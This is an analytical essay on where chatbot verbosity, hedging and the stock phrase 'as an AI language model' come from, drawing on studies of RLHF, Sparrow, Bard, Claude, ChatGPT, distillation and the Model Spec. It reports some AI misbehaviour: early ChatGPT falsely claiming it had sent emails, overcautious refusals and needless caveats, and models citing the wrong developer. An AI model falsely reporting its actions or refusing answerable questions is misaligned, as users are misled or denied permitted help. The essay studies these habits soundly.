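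YapBench can't show what caused the extra text. Borisov and colleagues consider it consistent with training that favors length, but they also describe evidence for a cause that need not involve ratings. They summarize work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) as showing that models write more when uncertain, even when told to be concise, and that the longer answers are often less accurate. Raters might reward such answers, but a model could also learn the habit from human writing, since people who don't know an answer tend to talk without giving one.

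Training on reasoning tasks is another possible cause. Models that learn to solve problems by writing out long chains of steps might carry that habit into ordinary answers. YapBench tested 14 models with reasoning both on and off, counting only the text that a user would see. Answers were longer with reasoning on for six models and shorter for eight. Many of the differences were tiny, but reasoning roughly tripled the excess length for Qwen-Plus and halved it for DeepSeek-V3.2.

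Reasoning before answering therefore doesn't generally make the visible answer longer. Reasoning training might still lengthen answers. Both settings usually run the same trained model, so any effect of that training could appear in both. To test this, researchers would have to compare versions of a model from before and after the reasoning training.

Preferences may partly explain even lengthy reasoning. Borisov and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chiang and Lee (2024) gave chatbots questions whose answers were already in the prompt. Models trained with RLHF still did unnecessary calculations, which sometimes led them to a wrong answer. GPT-4, used as a proxy for a reward model, tended to prefer the long answers even when they were wrong and the short ones were right.

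### Taste and instructions

These experiments show that training on preferences can make answers much longer, but they rarely separate raters' own tastes from developers' instructions. The StackExchange votes come closest, because forum users had no rater instructions from an AI developer, and the longer answer still won 59.6% of the time. Preference data can therefore favor long answers even if the developer never asked for them. But longer technical answers may also explain more or include working code, which gives forum users reasons besides length to vote for them.

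OpenAI's instructions for the Reddit summaries listed six qualities of a good summary, with more weight on those near the top. Capturing the essence of the post came first, and being "short and to-the-point" came fifth. Raters who chose a longer summary because it captured more of the post were following these instructions, even if they also liked longer summaries.

What raters are asked to judge may affect length more than an instruction about brevity does. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons in which Anthropic's raters judged harmlessness instead of helpfulness. This reward model tended to score shorter answers higher, with a correlation of about −0.3 between length and score, and reinforcement learning with it did not make answers longer. The researchers point out that a short answer, such as a refusal, is often harmless.

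That is the closest any of these studies comes to changing the instructions, but it changes too much at once, because raters judging harmlessness probably saw different conversations as well as answering a different question. OpenAI could have run a cleaner test with the Reddit summaries by showing the same raters the same pairs, with brevity moved from fifth place to first, and counting how often they still chose the longer summary.

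## Were chatbots told to say that they are AI language models?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it attributed both the chatbot's long answers and its habit of "restating that it's a language model trained by OpenAI" to biased training data and over-optimization. But the only bias the announcement described was the trainers' preference for longer answers, which doesn't explain where the phrase came from.

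A preference for length could have made the phrase more common. The reward model invented earlier adds a point for every hundred words, so the seven words "as a language model trained by OpenAI" add 0.07 points. At β = 0.1, that would raise the phrase's frequency from 5% of answers to about 10%. But "I hope you find this answer helpful" is also seven words long, so a preference for length can't explain why ChatGPT kept mentioning its origins.

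The company's name in the disclaimer is a better clue, because a rater who only wanted to stop the chatbot from posing as human could have written "I'm a computer program". ChatGPT's base model finished training in early 2022, so it can't have learned the disclaimer from ChatGPT answers that people posted online, though it may have read some text from earlier OpenAI models. The disclaimer more likely came from demonstrations, from the model-written suggestions that OpenAI gave its trainers, or from a prompt.

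It is tempting to treat any rule about self-description as a request for disclaimers. But a developer can forbid a chatbot to pose as human without asking it to announce that it is an AI, and can ask for the announcement without supplying the words. The public evidence on these points differs for four early chatbots:

| Chatbot | Did guidance forbid posing as human? | Did guidance ask for a disclaimer? | Did the developer supply wording? |
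|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow (DeepMind, 2022) | Yes | No | Yes, in a prompt |
| Bard (Google, 2023) | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| Claude (Anthropic, 2023 principles) | Yes | Nearly | No evidence |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | No evidence | For missing abilities, by example | No evidence |

"No evidence" means little for ChatGPT, because the rater instructions that OpenAI did not publish could have included a rule about self-description.

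### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented a research chatbot called Sparrow two months before ChatGPT's launch. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, divided good conversation into rules written in plain language and asked raters about each rule separately. Several of the rules concerned how Sparrow described itself. It was not supposed to:

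- pretend to have a body
- pretend to have a human identity or life history
- claim to have feelings, preferences or opinions
- build a relationship with the user
- claim to do things in the real world, such as sending an email

A chatbot can obey all five by saying nothing about itself. If a user asks for the capital of Peru, the answer "Lima" breaks none of them.

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes how the rules affected training. Participants compared several answers to the same question and picked the one they liked best, and the researchers used these choices to train an ordinary reward model. Participants also talked to Sparrow and tried to trick it into breaking a rule. The researchers used these conversations to train a separate "rule model", which estimates whether Sparrow has broken a given rule in a conversation. They then used both models to train Sparrow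 with reinforcement learning.

Unlike ordinary comparisons, this method records which rule a rater thought an answer broke, such as the rule against claiming feelings.

After training, participants could still trick Sparrow into breaking a rule 8% of the time. DeepMind's original dialogue model had broken the rules roughly three times as often. That is good evidence that training on the rules and ratings together changed the chatbot's behavior, but both figures also cover rules unrelated to self-description, such as those against threats and insults. On self-description, they count false claims rather than disclaimers, so Sparrow could have improved its score by saying that it was a computer program or by avoiding the subject.

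Sparrow at least sometimes said that it was a program. In DeepMind's example, a user who has been asking about the International Space Station asks whether Sparrow would go to space. Sparrow replies that it isn't a person and adds, "I'm a computer program, so I can't go anywhere!" DeepMind presents this as following the rule against pretending to have a human identity, though a plain "No" would also have followed that rule.

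The rule probably wasn't the only source of that reply. The researchers had also written a prompt for the model by hand that contained the line "I'm just a computer program, so I don't have opinions or feel emotions", and Sparrow's answer about space has much the same form. DeepMind therefore supplied wording for a disclaimer, but in the model's prompt rather than in instructions to raters. Glaese and colleagues also print conversations in which such a stock phrase appears where it doesn't fit.

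Retraining Sparrow with the same rules but without that line in the prompt would have helped separate the effect of the line from the effect of the rules. If the rules alone were enough to produce disclaimers, Sparrow would still have given them, though probably in more varied words.

### Google's guidance for Bard

In February 2023, Google asked its employees to rewrite bad answers from Bard, the chatbot it was preparing to release. Prabhakar Raghavan, the company's vice president for search, emailed them a list of dos and don'ts. According to a CNBC report cited in Palmer's *AI vs humans*, he told them not to present Bard as a person, suggest that it had emotions, or "claim to have human-like experiences".

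The employees' rewrites were meant as demonstrations. Entrepreneur's *Google Employees Have to Fix Bard’s Bad Responses After ‘Botched’ Rollout* quotes a line from the guidance, "Bard learns best by example". If Google trained Bard on the rewrites, the guidance could have affected Bard's style directly rather than through comparisons and a reward model.

None of the reported instructions calls for a disclaimer, but in some conversations following them makes a disclaimer hard to avoid. Suppose a user asks Bard how its weekend was. The employee rewriting the answer has to use the first person and sound polite and casual, but can't claim that Bard had a weekend or enjoyed it. Ignoring the question would be rude. The easiest solution is to write that Bard is an AI and doesn't have weekends, then ask about the user's.

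A request for a pancake recipe creates no such difficulty, so the guidance can explain disclaimers in reply to personal questions much better than disclaimers in front of recipes. Bard would have had to apply the lesson too broadly to add them to recipes, or learn the habit from something else.

The rewrites are also unlikely to have caused disclaimers in medical or legal answers. According to Search Engine Land, Google told employees not to rewrite answers that gave legal, medical or financial advice, and to give them a thumbs-down instead. A thumbs-down might discourage Bard from giving advice, but it gives Bard no example of what to say instead. None of these reports counts Bard's disclaimers before and after the rewriting, so they don't show whether it changed how often Bard used them.

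### Anthropic's early principles

Anthropic wrote guidance of this kind for AI models. In its Constitutional AI method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and an AI rater then uses such principles to choose between answers.

The first version of the constitution, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), says nothing about how a model should describe itself. It contains 16 pairs of instructions for criticizing and revising an answer, and 16 principles for comparing two answers. They deal mostly with harm, ethics and tone. A few encourage the model to sound human. Under one, the model picks the answer closest to what a wise person "like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say", and under another it revises an answer to sound more like a caring friend or therapist.

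By May 2023, the principles for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, covered how it described itself. The AI rater was to choose the answer least likely to imply that the model had a body, could act in the world, or had feelings, opinions or a human life history. Other principles favored answers that avoided implying desire, emotion or a lasting personal identity. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits some of these principles to Sparrow's rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic replaced the list with a longer document in January 2026.

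One of the 2023 principles is close to a request for a disclaimer. Under it, the AI rater should choose the answer that "most accurately represents yourself as an AI system", and not as a human or other entity. If two good pancake recipes were identical except that one started with "As an AI system, I can't taste pancakes, but here is a popular recipe", an AI rater that took the principle literally would choose that one, because only it represents the model as an AI.

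The principles based on Sparrow's rules could have a similar effect because Anthropic turned prohibitions into comparisons. Sparrow's rule prohibits pretending to have a human identity, and both recipes pass. Under Anthropic's version, the better answer is the one *least likely to imply* a human identity. The recipe with the disclaimer can win because an answer that denies being human is less likely to imply a human identity than one that leaves the matter open.

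The effect on Claude would also have depended on the rest of the list. By a direct count, six of its 58 principles discourage a chatbot from claiming to be human or to have a body, feelings or an identity of its own. Training applied one principle at a time. Suppose each was equally likely to be used, and the AI rater chose the answer with a disclaimer 80% of the time under those six and 50% of the time under the other 52. The rater would then choose the disclaimer in 53% of all comparisons. If 5% of answers had disclaimers at the start, reinforcement learning would raise that share to 15% at β = 0.1, or to 39% at β = 0.05.

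But the list also contained principles against answers that sound preachy, obnoxious or condescending, and an AI rater might well have found a needless disclaimer obnoxious. If the rater chose the answer with the disclaimer only about 46.5% of the time under the other 52 principles, the two effects would cancel out.

Experimental evidence suggests that principles like these can change how a model talks about itself. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied five traits they considered potentially harmful, including a stated desire for power and insistence on having a self-identity. They wrote four principles against each trait. An AI rater compared pairs of answers using one of the principles, chosen at random, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. In tests where one answer showed a trait and the other didn't,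 this reward model favored the answer without the trait significantly more often than reward models trained on people's ratings did.

The same researchers also trained a reward model using only general guidance to do what is best for humanity, and it did almost as well as the one trained on specific principles. A model can therefore learn to play down its identity from guidance that doesn't mention identity. This makes it risky to infer from a chatbot's disclaimers that somebody wrote a rule about them.

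Kundu and colleagues did not count disclaimers, but one of their examples contains one. They asked a model trained on people's ratings of helpfulness, and not on the written principles, whether it had a right to self-identity. Its reply included "As an artificial intelligence, I do not have a concrete self or identity". The researchers thought the reply potentially concerning because it also said that a sufficiently advanced AI *should* have the right to define itself.

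So this model could produce a disclaimer without the principles that Anthropic later published. Its raters probably had little detailed guidance either, as in Anthropic's other early work. But this is only one answer, to a question about the model's identity, so it doesn't show that the model brought up being an AI when nobody had asked.

### Schulman's thirty examples

The best evidence about ChatGPT comes from John Schulman's recollections in his 2024 interview with Patel. He said that early versions of the chatbot would act as though they could send an email or call an Uber. If a user asked whether it had sent an email, the model might reply that of course it had.

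OpenAI's team collected examples explaining that the model lacked a particular ability. Schulman recalled using "something like 30 examples", though he wasn't sure of the exact number. The examples worked even when mixed with the other training data, and the model also became more accurate in describing many abilities they hadn't covered.

This means that OpenAI deliberately taught ChatGPT one kind of AI disclaimer, since a chatbot that says it can't send email is telling the user what an AI cannot do. OpenAI had a good reason to do so, because a user who wrongly believes that the chatbot has sent an important email may not find out until it is too late.

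It is less clear that rater instructions contributed to these disclaimers. Schulman didn't say whether raters or OpenAI's researchers wrote the examples, or whether the team also added a rule to the instructions. He also didn't say that the examples included the phrase "a language model trained by OpenAI". The examples were about actions, whereas many of the disclaimers that annoyed users were about opinions and feelings.

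Thirty examples could be enough to teach a model this behavior, even though they would have made up less than one in 400 of the InstructGPT demonstrations in ChatGPT's training data, which covered about 13,000 prompts. A fine-tuned model learns which kind of answer goes with which kind of request. If the data contain only thirty requests for actions that the model can't perform, and all thirty answers explain this, the thousands of poems and summaries elsewhere in the data don't contradict the pattern, because they answer other kinds of request.

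Using thirty examples to teach a model to hedge about pumpkins would be much harder, because the data would contain many plain answers to similar questions.

Reinforcement learning could then have made the disclaimers far more common. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model gives a disclaimer in 1% of its answers to a certain kind of question, and that raters prefer the answer with the disclaimer 60% of the time. Training would raise the share to 37% at β = 0.1 and to 97% at β = 0.05. If the share started at zero, it would stay there. A few demonstrations can therefore have a large effect if they introduce a habit that raters or the reward model then favor.

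Schulman described the broad generalization as a success, but it could also have had a drawback. A model that has learned to say it can't send an email might also say it can't draft one. OpenAI's launch announcement mentioned roughly similar problems. ChatGPT sometimes claimed not to know an answer and then gave the right one when the user rephrased the question slightly, and training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. OpenAI didn't connect these problems with the thirty examples. It could have tested for a connection by training a second version of the model without those examples and asking both versions to draft and send emails.

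Schulman also said that chat data were easier to produce than data for OpenAI's earlier models because people had an intuitive sense of what "a helpful robot should be like". When trainers wrote the assistant's side of a conversation, some may have had it mention that it was an AI without being told to, because they imagined a robot would talk that way. If so, rewriting the instructions would have changed this habit only if the new ones told trainers to stop.

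### From a prohibition to a stock phrase

A rule against false claims can make disclaimers common even if it doesn't ask for them. Suppose a developer forbids a chatbot to claim that it has preferences, and a user asks for its favorite pizza topping. The chatbot would break the rule by saying that it loves mushrooms. It could say that mushrooms are hard to beat, which is probably acceptable but could pass for an opinion. It would clearly be allowed to say that, as an AI, it has no favorite but many people like mushrooms.

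Suppose a rule model like Sparrow's estimates the chance that each reply breaks the rule, and the reward is one minus that chance:

| Reply | Estimated chance of breaking the rule | Share before training | Share after, β = 0.1 | Share after, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love mushrooms." | 90% | 50% | under 1% | under 1% |
| "Mushrooms are hard to beat." | 15% | 40% | 52% | 23% |
| "As an AI, I don't have a favorite, but many people like mushrooms." | 2% | 10% | 48% | 77% |

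The disclaimer becomes more common for two reasons. Training nearly eliminates the false claim, and the other replies take its place, which alone would double the disclaimer's share to 20%. The rest of the increase occurs because the rule model gives the second reply a small probability of breaking the rule. This can happen even if no rater likes disclaimers, because the disclaimer is the safest way to comply.

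The developer could avoid much of this by adding a reward for answers that users find natural. Sparrow's training did include ratings of which answer people liked best. If participants had strongly disliked its disclaimers, those ratings could have offset the small advantage in the example.

That explains why a chatbot would give disclaimers, but not why it would use the same words each time. Part of the reason may be that the same disclaimer fits many questions. "Mushrooms are hard to beat" is only useful when someone asks about pizza or something similar, while "As an AI, I don't have personal preferences" works for pizza toppings, films and football teams. Training on any of these subjects therefore makes the disclaimer more likely on the others. The formula for reinforcement learning treats each prompt separately, but training a real model on one prompt also affects its answers to others.

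Refusals can become formulaic in the same way. *Constitutional AI* includes a question about why prisons hold so many Black and Brown people, with an answer from an earlier Anthropic model trained on people's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The whole answer is "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content". The same sentence would fit thousands of other sensitive questions, and it is unlikely to offend because it makes no claims.

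Demonstrations can also teach a model to use specific wording. A model trained on thirty examples that all begin with the same seven words is likely to repeat them, but it should learn a wider range if thirty people each write an explanation in their own way. ChatGPT's trainers had access to model-written suggestions, which would tend to make their demonstrations more alike and could pass a phrase from one model to the next without anyone having asked for it.

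Anthropic has said that some models it trained on written principles against harmful and unethical answers became "judgmental or annoying", a style that nobody had requested. It responded by adding principles in favor of a more proportionate tone. A developer that has only forbidden its chatbot to pose as human may likewise need a second rule against mentioning that it is an AI when the user has no reason to care.

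## Why do models with other raters say "as an AI language model"?

A model can learn the phrase from another chatbot's text, even if nobody asked its raters for it. Zephyr, a small chatbot from the AI company Hugging Face, had no human raters. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning a base model on 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model. The resulting chatbot tended to open its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car.

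Hugging Face gave no rater instructions that could explain the "as an AI language model" disclaimers. These almost certainly came from GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, so a chatbot's disclaimers can be poor evidence of what its developer asked for.

### Three ways to pick up the phrase

Some developers deliberately train on ChatGPT's answers because it is much cheaper than paying people to write demonstrations. In his 2024 interview with Patel, Schulman said he expected smaller companies to do this to get started. He thought larger ones probably didn't, since it would break other companies' terms of service and hurt their pride. The practice has continued. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026), a report on a legal chatbot, lists 12,500 ChatGPT conversations among its 100,000 fine-tuning examples.

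A developer can also train on another chatbot's answers without knowing it. Schulman suggested that people hired to write answers might give the task to their favorite chatbot and paste in the result. He called this "unintentional distillation" (distillation means training one model on another's output) and thought it might explain some of the similarity between chatbots' styles. He didn't estimate how often it happens.

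At least one project addressed the risk in its instructions. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a dataset written by volunteers. Their guidelines told them not to paste text from other sources without editing it, and added, "This includes ChatGPT." A volunteer who changed a few words of a ChatGPT answer would have followed that rule and could easily have left the disclaimer in.

Even a small amount of pasting could matter. Suppose raters paste in a tenth of their demonstrations, and a fifth of the pasted answers contain an AI disclaimer. The fine-tuned model would include a disclaimer in about 2% of its answers. If raters preferred the answer with the disclaimer in 55% of comparisons, reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 would raise that rate to 13%. If they preferred it in only 45%, the rate would fall to about 0.3%. So pasted text can introduce a phrase that no instruction mentions,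 but the ratings affect how often the final model uses it.

The third route is the web. Know Your Meme's *As an AI Language Model* traces the phrase's spread during 2023. People found it in Amazon reviews and Twitter posts in April, and someone found it in many research papers on Google Scholar in August. A base model trained on such pages could have learned the phrase before its developer collected any demonstrations.

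### How readily style transfers

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues measured what a model learns from ChatGPT's answers. They gathered conversations users had shared on the website ShareGPT, answers from a public research dataset, and exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. They fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of this text and compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's. Because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, they also compared those answers with each other.

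| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | Before fine-tuning | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

By the end of fine-tuning, the imitation models matched ChatGPT's use of lists almost as well as ChatGPT's own answers matched each other. They had also learned which questions ChatGPT answers at length, so copying could spread long answers as well as disclaimers. GPT-4 judged 57% of their answers authoritative in tone before fine-tuning and 99% after the first 20 million tokens.

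The models did not learn ChatGPT's knowledge as they had learned its style. On a test of factual questions, the larger LLaMA model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Crowdworkers still rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. If style impresses raters this easily, training on their comparisons is unlikely to remove a copied style that sounds competent.

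Gudibande and colleagues found that the imitation models produced less toxic text as they trained on more ChatGPT data, because the models learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. The researchers did not count AI disclaimers, but a model that learned ChatGPT's lists and refusals from these conversations probably learned its stock phrases too.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, help explain why style is so easy to teach. They had a fine-tuned chatbot write an answer, then checked how its base model ranked each token, given the question and the answer so far. For Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chatbot, the base model ranked the chatbot's token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of those were words that set the tone or structure, such as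 "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or words used in refusals and safety warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry".

These figures understate the effect of fine-tuning. The base model always had the chatbot's own words up to that point, so it never had to start the answer. Once an answer begins "I'm sorry, but I", even a base model will probably continue with a refusal. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences near the beginning of answers, where AI disclaimers usually appear.

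Fine-tuning can therefore spread a stock phrase just by making its first few words more likely. Suppose a base model begins one answer in 10,000 with "As an AI" and follows those words with "language model" half the time, so the full phrase opens one answer in 20,000. If fine-tuning raises the frequency of "As an AI" to one answer in ten and changes nothing else, the full phrase will open one answer in 20.

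Lin and colleagues also got base models to behave like chatbots without fine-tuning. Their 1,011-token prompt contained general instructions and three sample answers. The samples opened with a greeting, and two listed numbered points and ended by offering more help. OpenAI's models gave the base model Mistral 7B an average score of 4.63 out of 5 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version.

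The prompt also changed the length of answers. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 87 words after plainly written samples and 200 after the restyled ones, although no one had rated anything. The samples may not explain the whole difference, because the prompt also asked for "detailed information". It told the model that it was an AI assistant, too, but none of the three sample answers contained the phrase "as an AI language model". The experiment shows that a few examples can produce the general style of an assistant, but without a count of how often the model used the phrase anyway, it leaves open whether they produce this disclaimer.

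### Models that claim to be someone else's

A chatbot could say "as an AI" without having copied the phrase from another chatbot, since two developers with similar aims might both teach their models to say it. Similar aims are a much weaker explanation when a chatbot names another company as its developer, because no company would ask its raters for that.

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collects several of the many documented cases. In one, Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it. When a user asked about its programming interface, it gave a link to OpenAI's. iFlytek denied that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and blamed widely used public training data that happened to include OpenAI links.

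The same researchers asked 27 models questions about their identity and found that seven gave confused answers. They then compared the confused models' answers to other questions. The wording differed a lot from model to model, so they concluded that the models had made up their identities and had not copied another model.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Spark's distinct output is a good reason to think it isn't ChatGPT under another name. But a model could learn to say "OpenAI" from a few thousand ChatGPT answers and otherwise write quite differently from ChatGPT, because most of its training data came from elsewhere.

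Later studies found the same confusion in newer models. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed the wrong developer at least once. Five named OpenAI, including models from the Allen Institute for AI and ByteDance. DeepSeek and Anthropic were the next most common wrong answers, each named by four models.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) got much higher rates by hiding the question inside a story, a puzzle or a picture and pressing models that avoided answering. The 16 models directly claimed a false identity in 0% to 82% of conversations, depending on the model. These prompts pushed models to deduce an answer, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

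Developers seem able to correct the problem. Krishna and Jain found that the rate fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of the Chinese model Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. Spark had also improved by the time Li, Zhuang and colleagues tested it, apparently because iFlytek had taught it a new stock self-description to replace the old one. It answered every question about its identity with the same speech, which began "Hello, I am iFLYTEK Spark, developed by iFLYTEK".

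A false identity is stronger evidence of copied text than a disclaimer is, but it doesn't show how the text got into the training data. Bard, for example, told users who asked in Chinese that Baidu had developed it. Google might have trained Bard on output from Baidu's chatbot, or on Chinese web pages where Baidu's name often appeared next to the word "chatbot". Web text may also explain why models that name the wrong developer most often name OpenAI, since it is the company that people write about most. A correct identity doesn't rule out copying, because a developer can replace "OpenAI" with its own name throughout the data before training.

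### Deleting the phrase from the training data

Several developers of open models thought copied answers were causing the disclaimers, so they removed those answers. Hugging Face filtered the 1.47 million conversations it had used for Zephyr, partly to remove the unwanted openings, and kept about 200,000. *GEITje 7B Ultra* (2024) describes a Dutch chatbot whose training text came from GPT-4. Its developer deleted every example that contained the Dutch for "AI assistant" or "AI model", mentioned ChatGPT or a knowledge cutoff, or included an apology.

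Hobbyists did the same with other ChatGPT data. In *sharegpt dataset*, on Hugging Face, winglian asked for a new version of a chatbot, trained on an edited ShareGPT collection with fewer "as an AI model" answers. QuixiAI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored* went beyond disclaimers and left out answers that contained "alignment / moralizing". According to Hartford's *Uncensored Models*, people started such projects because open models had picked up ChatGPT's refusals from their training data.

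Deleting examples by keyword misses some disclaimers and removes some unrelated text. *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023) gives its full list of keywords, which includes "ai language model", "ai assistant", "apologize" and "i cannot". The researchers dropped an example if any of these appeared in the question or the answer. This filter would miss "I don't have personal experiences" and even "as an AI model", but it would delete a user's request for help with a letter that begins "I apologize".

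Tunstall and colleagues did not report how often Zephyr used disclaimers before and after filtering, and the other developers' accounts of their filters don't include such counts either. Hugging Face's observation that the unfiltered model had the habit is useful, but there is no matching observation of the filtered model to compare it with.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, did compare models trained with and without these phrases, though they measured something else. They were studying a dataset about Singaporean culture in which thousands of answers contained statements like "as an AI". They fine-tuned three chatbots on versions of the dataset with and without such statements, then asked them harmful questions. The table shows how often each chatbot gave an unsafe answer when the training answers otherwise had the same format:

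| Chatbot | Trained with the AI statements | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3% | 39% |
| Mistral | 24% | 38% |
| Qwen2 | 4% | 6% |

The researchers think the statements reinforce the identity that a chatbot learned during its earlier safety training. If they are right, developers who delete the phrase may also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, at least in models like Llama 3. The experiment also shows a phrase in the demonstrations can affect answers to questions unrelated to the dataset's subject. But it does not show whether the chatbots said "as an AI" less often.

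Even a careful count would only test the effect of the demonstrations. If Zephyr had used disclaimers in 10% of its answers before the filtering and 1% afterward, that would be strong evidence that it had learned them from GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations. But it wouldn't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned them from rater instructions, from examples that OpenAI's researchers wrote, or from a preference its reward model had picked up by accident.

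### Where the copying started

Copying can explain why many companies' chatbots use ChatGPT's phrase, but not where ChatGPT got it. Its base model predates any ChatGPT text on the web, and if its trainers took the phrase from an earlier OpenAI model's suggestion, we would still need to explain where that model got it.

Models don't need to copy ChatGPT to give disclaimers either, since Sparrow gave them before ChatGPT launched. Copying better explains why so many later disclaimers have the same wording.

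Both explanations can also be true of the same chatbot. It might pick up the phrase by accident from ChatGPT's text, then keep it because the developer's own guidance leads raters to prefer answers that are clear about being an AI. Rewriting that guidance would make the phrase less common, even though the guidance did not introduce it.

For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI could look for the earliest demonstrations that contain the phrase and check whether a trainer, a researcher or a model wrote them. If trainers wrote the phrase, OpenAI would still need to check whether their instructions at the time asked for it.

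## What happened to these habits when the written guidance changed?

The timing gives little support to the idea that published guidance drives these habits. OpenAI announced fewer unnecessary caveats in its *Model Release Notes* in March 2026 and fewer overly long answers that May, but it listed no revision of its published guidance between December 2025 and August 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules. On the same day, it made some versions of ChatGPT more concise but did not change its main paid model.

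The guidance is OpenAI's Model Spec, which is easier to study than the early rater instructions because anyone can compare its versions, but it is an imperfect substitute for them. OpenAI published the May 2024 draft before using it with raters in that form, and also planned to explore how far models could learn from the text directly (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024).

By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) was addressing most of the Model Spec to the model itself and training its models to follow the principles in it. A change in the Model Spec could therefore affect a chatbot without any rater reading it. OpenAI also conceded that the public version might leave out some details, so raters could have worked under rules that the public never saw.

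### Guidance on uncertainty

In the 2024 draft, OpenAI ranked the possible answers to a hard question from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This instruction is much more specific than telling raters to reward epistemic humility. A rater who applied it to the cannonball question would rank "It would almost certainly burst" above InstructGPT's 97 words of caveats. If the earlier instruction caused over-hedging, training on such rankings should reduce over-hedging on easy questions.

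The ranking doesn't settle how much a model should hedge when it is unsure, though. Suppose the five outcomes are worth a, b, 0, −c and −d points, and the model's best guess has probability p of being right. A confident answer is worth pa − (1 − p)d on average, and a hedged one pb − (1 − p)c. The confident answer is better when

p / (1 − p) > (d − c) / (a − b)

Here are three sets of invented scores that all respect OpenAI's ranking. In each, a confident right answer is worth 2 points, a hedged right one 1, no answer 0, and a hedged wrong one −1:

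| Score for a confident wrong answer | When hedging is the best choice |
|---|---|
| −2 | Never |
| −4 | When p is between 50% and 75% |
| −10 | When p is between 50% and 90% |

If the steps in the ranking are equally spaced, the model should answer confidently when it is more than 50% sure and give no answer below that. Two developers could use the same ranking but space it differently, and so build chatbots that hedge at very different rates. OpenAI told the model to adjust its hedging where a wrong answer could do serious harm, which is like moving down the table.

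Comparisons may not show a reward model how much better one kind of answer is than another, because the gaps it learns between their scores depend on how consistently raters prefer one kind to the other. If all raters followed the ranking perfectly, their choices would reveal only the order, and the size of any finite gap would come from the model's training settings. With real raters, the gaps depend partly on their mistakes.

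Raters who miss as many factual errors as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did could also defeat the purpose of the ranking, because they could follow it carefully and still reward false claims stated confidently.

OpenAI also suggested that a model with no good guess could write "I don't know" or "I'm not sure", and that one with a doubtful guess could write "I think" or "It might be". InstructGPT hedged about the pumpkin by listing factors. If later models replaced such lists with short admissions of doubt, mainly on hard questions, the guidance would explain the change better than a general preference for confident answers. But people use these phrases all the time, so a rise in their frequency alone would be weak evidence that the guidance had an effect.

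OpenAI doesn't favor plain answers in all the examples it published with the draft. In one, a user asks whether the model knows that the Earth is flat. The ideal reply mentions that some people believe this, then gives the scientific consensus that the Earth is roughly a sphere. When the user insists, the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, and OpenAI rates a reply that firmly disagrees as worse.

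That example illustrates a rule against trying to change people's minds. The rule still requires the model to present the facts, and OpenAI specifically asked for feedback on it. But a rater who learned more from the examples than from the ranking could reasonably conclude that the model should back away from a settled fact when a user objects. The same document could push raters toward plain answers to some factual questions and evasive answers to others.

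Later versions kept the request to admit uncertainty. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the guidelines in the February 2025 version. Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the document, and context can override them. In an October 2025 example from OpenAI, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A user who asks for a quick guess might similarly lift the one on expressing uncertainty.

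In the October 2025 version, OpenAI lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 version makes honesty and transparency one of five core values, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. OpenAI therefore didn't stop asking for humility between 2024 and 2026. If its models hedged less by the end of that period, dropping that request is unlikely to be the reason, but clearer guidance on when to hedge could be.

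### Guidance on length

The 2024 draft gave raters reasons to prefer both long and short answers. OpenAI wanted the model to be thorough and to produce something the user could use immediately, such as a complete email instead of a partial one. But it also wanted the model to avoid repeating what it had already told the user, and to produce only the requested content when the output would go to software rather than a person.

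OpenAI's example of a Valentine's Day card shows how these rules could conflict. A user asks for help writing a card to their husband. One reply is a finished letter, and the other suggests brainstorming and asks for a good memory from the past year. The letter is more complete, but OpenAI prefers the question because it wants the model to ask when a request is significantly unclear.

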